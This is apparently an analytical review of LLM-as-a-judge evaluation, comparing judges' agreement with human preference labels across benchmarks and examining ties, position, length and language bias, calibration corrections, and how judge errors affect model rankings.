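Comparing pairs removes some of the disagreement found in ratings, but differences in taste affect both methods. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five raters judged the same 612 pairs of images, once by choosing between the images and once by scoring each image separately. The researchers then converted the scores into choices. At least four of the five raters agreed on 65.6% of pairs with direct choices and 52.7% with converted scores. Chance-corrected agreement rose only from 0.306 with converted scores to 0.373 with direct choices, so most of the disagreement remained.

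A benchmark could collect one vote on most pairs to rank models, and five or more votes on each of about 500 randomly chosen pairs to test automated judges. That sample would measure an agreement rate near 80% to within about four percentage points. It should be random because choosing pairs on which people already disagree would make any judge look better than people.

Researchers could then hold out one rater at a time and score both that rater and the judge against the remaining raters. MultiPref's four votes already allow this, because the three remaining raters cannot split evenly unless one of them calls a tie. To study disputed pairs separately, one group of raters should identify them and another should supply the labels, as He et al. did with two groups of three.

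Such tests are impossible with benchmarks that publish only a final label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collects three to five judgements per pair, keeps the three that agree most closely, and rounds their average. Suppose five people rate their preference as −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The three closest are 1, 2 and 2, so the label records a clear preference for the second answer and leaves out the two people who preferred the first.

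An alternative is to keep the proportion of raters who chose each answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does this with MultiPref's overall verdicts, leaving out ties. If three of four people prefer the first answer, its label is 0.75. A judge that gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred is nearly right, while one that gives it 100% is overconfident, although both match the majority. Four votes give only a rough estimate of the true proportion, so comparing a judge's probabilities with these labels is more reliable when averaged over many pairs than for a single pair.

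A benchmark should also identify its raters by group and, where possible, have two groups label some of the same pairs. This is rare. Narayanan checked 13 datasets used to test judges and found only SummEval suitable for comparing two panels item by item. MultiPref was not among the 13, and it has two raters per group, fewer than the three the check required. The expert check of Chatbot Arena votes did compare two groups on the same battles, but each battle had only two experts and one voter. With three or more raters in each group, researchers could shuffle the group labels and see how much of the difference between the groups remains.

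## The same judges across several benchmarks

An LLM judge can match the labels 60% of the time on one benchmark and nearly 90% on another. Figures from different papers can't explain the gap, because the papers also use different judges and prompts. Two studies ran the same judges with the same instructions on several benchmarks.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* used five sets of pairs. Its main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, which read both answers and stated how confident it was that a person would prefer the first. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) used eight benchmarks. Its judges scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and a judge was correct on a pair if it gave the preferred response the higher score. The table shows results for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Llama 3.3 70B, one of the judges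 in the second paper.

| Judge | Benchmark (pairs) | Agreement | Chance | Ties | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | PKU, safety prompts (73,900) | 63% | 50% | Not offered | A person's choice of the more helpful answer |
| Muse | Arena conversations (53,800) | 63% | 50% | Dropped | One user's vote |
| Muse | PPE, human votes (10,200) | 64% | 50% | Dropped | One user's vote |
| Muse | MT-Bench, first turn (709) | 79% | 50% | Dropped | Majority vote, often of one person |
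| Muse | RewardBench (3,000) | 86% | 50% | None | Fixed right answer |
| Llama | JudgeBench (620) | 60% | 50% | Equal scores decided at random | Fixed right answer |
| Llama | MT-Bench (890) | 65% | 50% | Human ties dropped, equal scores decided at random | Human votes |
| Llama | RewardBench 2 (1,825) | 72% | 50% | Equal scores decided at random | Fixed right answer |
| Llama | LFQA (1,059) | 75% | 50% | As for MT-Bench | Human or GPT-4 preference |
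| Llama | Auto-J (1,019) | 77% | 50% | As for MT-Bench | Human or GPT-4 preference |
| Llama | RewardBench (2,984) | 84% | 50% | Equal scores decided at random | Fixed right answer |
| Llama | HHH-Alignment (221) | 85% | 50% | As for MT-Bench | Human or GPT-4 preference |
| Llama | PreferenceBench (1,998) | 88% | 50% | As for MT-Bench | Human or GPT-4 preference |

Muse's agreement varies by 23 points and Llama's by 28. Differences in chance agreement or human ties can't explain this, because chance agreement is 50% in every row and no row includes ties.

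### Ties and the way judges score

How researchers count a judge's ties can change its agreement rate by more than 20 points. In a separate test, Girrbach and colleagues compared Llama's scores with GPT-4's preferences on 5,000 pairs of responses. Llama gave the preferred response a higher score in 61.2% of pairs, a lower score in 11.7% and an equal score in 27.1%. Its agreement rate is 61% if ties count as errors, 75% if a coin toss decides them, and 84% if they are left out.

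Many of these ties come from the coarse scale. A judge that gives two responses an 8 may have come closer to giving one of them a 9. Girrbach and colleagues captured this difference by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A response with a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 9 scores 8.4. This raised Llama's accuracy from 72% to 85% on RewardBench 2, from 60% to 65% on JudgeBench and from 65% to 67% on MT-Bench. The judge and the pairs were the same, so the scoring method accounts for part of the spread in the table.

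Differences in the judges' ability do not fully explain why the two MT-Bench results, 79% and 65%, are so far apart. Muse and Llama do about equally well on RewardBench, and even Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller judge, reached 80% on MT-Bench in the CallM study after a correction to its confidence. The two studies also prepared the votes differently. The CallM researchers took the majority vote and dropped comparisons on which people split evenly, while Girrbach and colleagues removed only repeated records. If two people chose opposite answers, both records may remain, and any judge will get exactly one of them right. Reading both answers together may also have helped Muse, but neither study tests these explanations.

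Keeping ties as a third option lowers the agreement expected by chance. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, the majority of eight LLM judges matched the human label about 48% to 50% of the time, compared with 63% for Muse on Arena votes. Assuming that chance means guessing evenly among the options, the judges covered about 24% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement on LLMAdBench, and Muse covered 26% on Arena.

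Chance agreement can differ between judges even when there are only two options. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of comparisons (kappa 0.44), and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9% (kappa 0.27). These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini, probably because Gemini chose the more popular of the two models being compared more often. With only 100 comparisons, the difference in kappa could be sampling noise.

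### How similar the two answers are

The difference in quality between the two answers is the best-supported explanation for the remaining differences in agreement. In the table, agreement is high on RewardBench, which often pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, or correct work with work that has a planted error. Agreement is low on JudgeBench and PKU, where the same model wrote both answers in a pair. JudgeBench's labels are based on fixed right answers and PKU's on human choices, so this pattern does not depend on the type of label.

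The table alone cannot prove the point, because these benchmarks also differ in topic and age. Stronger evidence comes from within MT-Bench, where GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% on evenly matched models to nearly 100% on the most unequal ones. The judge, questions and raters were the same throughout. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports a similar pattern among LLM judges, which agreed with each other most when comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, or Gemini 3 Pro with the small Gemma 3 4B, and least when comparing two sizes of Qwen3.

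Similarity isn't the only factor, though. After correction, Qwen2.5-7B matched 68% of PKU labels but only 61% of Arena votes, while Muse scored almost the same on both. PKU's answers come from small models of the Alpaca family, and a small judge may detect their faults more easily than the differences between newer chatbots.

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) point out that developers mostly compare systems of similar ability, such as two versions of one model, while researchers often test judges on systems that differ more in ability, like those in MT-Bench.

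### Explanations with weaker support

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an LLM judge matched the majority of human raters 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. Most of this gap probably comes from comparing the judge with a majority vote rather than with one person. If opinion were split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, 56% agreement would mean that about 67% of people preferred the more popular response. One person would then match the majority of a large group about 67% of the time. In a fairer test that left out one person at a time, the judge matched the remaining raters at least as well as that person did in 84.1% of cases.

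Pooling can't explain much of the gap between MT-Bench and Arena, because most MT-Bench comparisons have only one or two votes. But judges often reach similar scores on sets of single votes, perhaps because differences in taste limit every judge when votes aren't pooled. On untied comparisons, GPT-4o matched 68% of the votes in PPE, and Prolific's predictions matched about 66% of those in HUMAINE. In *DSArena* (2026), people gave data-analysis tasks to two AI agents and voted for the better report. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each matched between 66.2% and 67.2% of 500 votes.

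*Preference or correctness.* Benchmarks with labels based on correctness can still be hard for judges. Llama scored 84% on RewardBench but 60% on JudgeBench, though both have fixed right answers. The type of label may matter more when the better-looking answer is wrong. In DSArena, the three judges identified 37 comparisons in which one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Each judge chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users did so in 40.5%. However, the judges decided which report was more correct, so the result does not show that the users were wrong.

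Prometheus, a model trained to judge responses, scored 89% on PreferenceBench, which was created by Prometheus's developers, but between 51% and 71% on the other benchmarks in Girrbach and colleagues' study. This is probably because its training taught it the standards behind PreferenceBench's labels, although the study does not test this directly.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) compares 11 LLMs with human raters on 20 datasets. Agreement varied substantially with the quality being judged, the raters' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Topic is a plausible cause of this variation, but several of these factors usually change together, so its separate effect is unknown.

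*Language.* Han and Kim split their Arena comparisons by language, and the five judges agreed with voters about as well on the non-English ones as on the English ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's kappa was 0.29 in English and 0.33 in other languages, and GPT-6 Luna's was 0.05 in both. Averaging across the non-English languages could still hide poor results in rarer ones.

Longer conversations can't explain the low Arena figure in the table, because the researchers kept only single-turn conversations. GPT-4 also reached 85% on each of MT-Bench's two turns with ties excluded. Neither result covers conversations longer than two turns.

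### Position, length and language bias in newer judges

Position bias remains large in some recent judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, shown in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of cases for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 changed its choice in 55.6% of cases on one of two sets of long texts.

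This limits how often a judge can agree with people. When a judge changes its choice after a swap, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its average accuracy on that pair is 50%. If this happens on a share f of pairs, its overall accuracy can't exceed

1 − f/2

even if it is right on every other pair. The limit is 88% for a judge that changes on 24% of pairs, and about 73% for one that changes on 53%. A judge can raise this limit by combining its confidence from both orders, but only if it is more confident in the order where it is right.

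Judges no longer always favor the first answer. In the tests for *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped. It chose whichever summary came second in 87% of these pairs and whichever came first in only one pair. The same model gave consistent verdicts on 83% of Arena comparisons, so the size of the bias also depends on the task.

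A more consistent judge doesn't necessarily agree more with people. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5 had the most consistent verdicts, at 89%, but a lower kappa with voters than Haiku 4.5.

A judge's preference for length lowers its agreement with people only where the judge values length more than they do. In *DSArena*, the rates at which people and judges chose the report with more words differed by only 2.9 points, so correcting the judges for word count would have done little to bring them closer to people. People were much more likely than the judges to choose the report with more figures (69.7%, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges) and the one with more pages.

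Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of language bias in *Fairness or Fluency?*. They gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, exam questions in 15 languages, each with one right and one wrong answer. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The judges also did worse in Chinese and Japanese than in Italian, although models are usually trained on more Chinese and Japanese text. For one judge that the paper examines by subject, the gap between English and other languages was smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

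Zhou, Luo and colleagues also had judges compare an English answer with one in another language. If a judge is right 85% of the time when the English answer is correct and 65% when the other answer is, its average accuracy is 75%, but the 20-point difference shows that it favours English. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English, while others favoured the language of the question. GPT-5.1 judged each pair in only one order, so position bias may have affected its results.

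Judge models may prefer English because they favor predictable text, and English is more predictable to them. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained on several languages, predictability explained only part of the preference. The correlation between predictability and the judge's choices was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in absolute value, and the judge still preferred English to Chinese when the answers were equally predictable. The study's labels are correct exam answers, so it doesn't show how much language bias changes agreement with human preferences. The effect on Arena-style votes is probably smaller, because both models usually answer in the user's language.

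### What the corrections recover

CallM corrects a judge's confidence after the verdict. Suppose Muse is 80% confident in the first answer on 1,000 pairs where that answer is longer, but people prefer it in only 650. Muse's confidence on such pairs should be 65%. CallM makes such corrections for many groups of pairs at once. To find groups where the confidence is wrong, it trains a machine learning model on human labels, using the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ as inputs.

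Lowering confidence from 80% to 65% doesn't change the verdict. Agreement improves only when confidence crosses 50%. If the correction reverses 20% of verdicts, and the new choice is right 60% of the time, the judge gains

0.20 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.04

or four points. The confidence of a judge can therefore become much more accurate while its agreement rate rises only slightly.

The next table shows accuracy before and after correction. The middle column gives the best result from four other methods on each benchmark, including judging in both orders and adjusting for length. The last column shows CallM with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge.

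| Benchmark | Muse, uncorrected | Muse, best other method | Muse with CallM | Qwen with CallM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 63% | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| Arena conversations | 63% | 65% | 68% | 61% |
| PPE, human votes | 64% | 66% | 67% | 61% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 79% | 81% | 81% | 80% |
| RewardBench | 86% | 88% | 93% | 84% |

CallM raised Muse's agreement by two to seven points, and the other methods raised it by only one or two. Those smaller gains may not come from removing bias. Temperature scaling in its usual form only makes all of a judge's confidence values more or less extreme, which should not change any verdict. Yet it has nearly the same accuracy as the other methods in the paper, so part of the gain may come from a detail such as how the researchers handled a confidence of exactly 50%.

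CallM's larger gains also don't measure bias alone, because the program trained on labels from four-fifths of each benchmark and had information about the content of the answers, so it could learn what that benchmark's raters liked. On RewardBench, it could have learned typical features of the chosen responses. Researchers would need labels for a new benchmark before using CallM on it, and the method helped least on MT-Bench, where it had only a few hundred labels to train on.

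The corrections also do not narrow the gap between scores on different benchmarks. Muse's scores ranged from 63% to 86% before CallM and from 67% to 93% afterwards. Biases that CallM can detect are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the same judge agrees with RewardBench's labels much more often than with Arena's voters.

### How errors cancel in a ranking

The AlpacaEval benchmark ranks models with an LLM judge. Each model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares its answers with those of a fixed opponent, also GPT-4 Turbo. A model's score is its average chance of winning. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), AlpacaEval's developers validated the method against 20,000 human annotations. They did not correct for answer length at first because the human annotators also preferred longer answers.

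Developers could exploit this. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that telling a version of GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed moved its win rate against its own standard answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction works like Arena's style control, but it also allows for the difficulty of the instruction:

1 / (1 + e^−(m + b × tanh(d) + h))

Here m is the difference between the models, d is the standardised difference in length, b is the effect of length and h is the effect of the instruction. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. Setting d to zero removes the effect of length. With this correction, the win rate of GPT-4 Turbo varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

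The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Both correlations are high partly because the models ranged widely in quality, from Alpaca-7B, with a win rate of 2.6%, to GPT-4 Turbo. Length still affects the corrected win rate somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%.

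A ranking can be this accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and two judges look at the same pairs:

| | Disagreements where people chose A | Disagreements where people chose B | Agreement | Wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | – | 60 |
| Judge 1, errors spread evenly | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 70% | 54 |
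| Judge 2, errors favour B | 15 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 85% | 45 |

Judge 1 disagrees with people twice as often as Judge 2 but still ranks A first, while Judge 2 will rank B first however many comparisons it makes. Judge 1's errors narrow A's lead without reversing it, so it needs more comparisons to establish the order. Detecting a 54% win rate takes about six times as many comparisons as detecting a 60% win rate.

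*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) examines when an imperfect judge's scores still rank models correctly. If answers are only good or bad, it is enough that the judge treats every model alike. Suppose it accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A model with 70% good answers then scores 65%, and one with 60% good answers scores 60%, so the order is right.

With three or more grades, a judge that treats every model alike can still rank them wrongly. Suppose a good answer is worth 2 points, a fair one 1 and a bad one 0. Model A gives only fair answers and averages 1.0. Model B gives 55% good and 45% bad answers and averages 1.1. If the judge recognises good and bad answers but mistakes half of all fair answers for good ones, A gets 1.5 and wrongly ranks above B. The judge would misgrade fair answers from either model, but this raises only A's score because B gives none.

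### Errors that favour particular models

Arena comparisons show both patterns. In Han and Kim's study, human votes established a clear winner for 23 pairs of models. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the same winner as the human votes in 22 pairs, although their kappas on single comparisons were only 0.27 and 0.30. They usually needed 25 verdicts per pair to do so reliably, while eight pairs took 50 or more human votes. Even with up to 100 verdicts, Opus 5.5 failed to settle on the human winner in eight pairs and GPT-6 Luna in 16.

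Adding a second judge only partly solved this problem. Haiku and Luna reached the same clear conclusion on eight of the 23 pairs and were right on seven of them, but they left the other 15 undecided. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and got only one wrong.

Some of the errors varied with the company that made the model being judged. Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's models 0.10 higher than voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1, and both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while voters ranked it seventh. Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's models by 0.25. In a separate analysis of twelve judges, Arena (2026) found that they preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. Han and Kim note that even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

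Flash-Lite favoured Google's models by 0.16, yet its ranking was one of the two closest to the human ranking. Voters had already put Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Gemini 2.5 Flash fourth, so favouring Google mostly widened existing gaps. Haiku also favoured Google's models, and it scored Anthropic's, which voters ranked last, lower than people did. Both judges might have produced much worse rankings if voters had liked Google's models less. Good agreement on one ranking is therefore limited evidence that a judge will rank a different set of models correctly.

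Like AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, the set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, compares every model with a fixed opponent. A judge's bias for or against that opponent affects every model's score, so it partly cancels out when models are compared, but a bias towards one of the candidates does not cancel out. Strong models also become hard to separate once they nearly always beat the opponent. If two models lead it by 3.0 and 3.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale, they win 95% and 97% of comparisons, although the better one would beat the other 60% of the time.

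*JuStRank* (Gera et al.) compares the model rankings produced by 48 combinations of judge and scoring method with a leaderboard based on human votes. Such comparisons can reveal a judge's bias towards particular models. A benchmark with only item-level labels could also reveal this bias by reporting the judge's average error for each model.

Rankings by LLM judges don't always match human rankings as well as AlpacaEval's did. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, the rank correlation between judges and human panels was typically 0.35 or lower. On DSArena, the correlation was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna, although the judges' rates of agreement with humans on single comparisons differed by only one point. Sonnet 5.5's correlation was 0.78 on Han and Kim's Arena data. Noise in DSArena's human ranking may explain part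 of the difference, because that ranking is based on 500 votes for 66 pairs of models, fewer than eight per pair.
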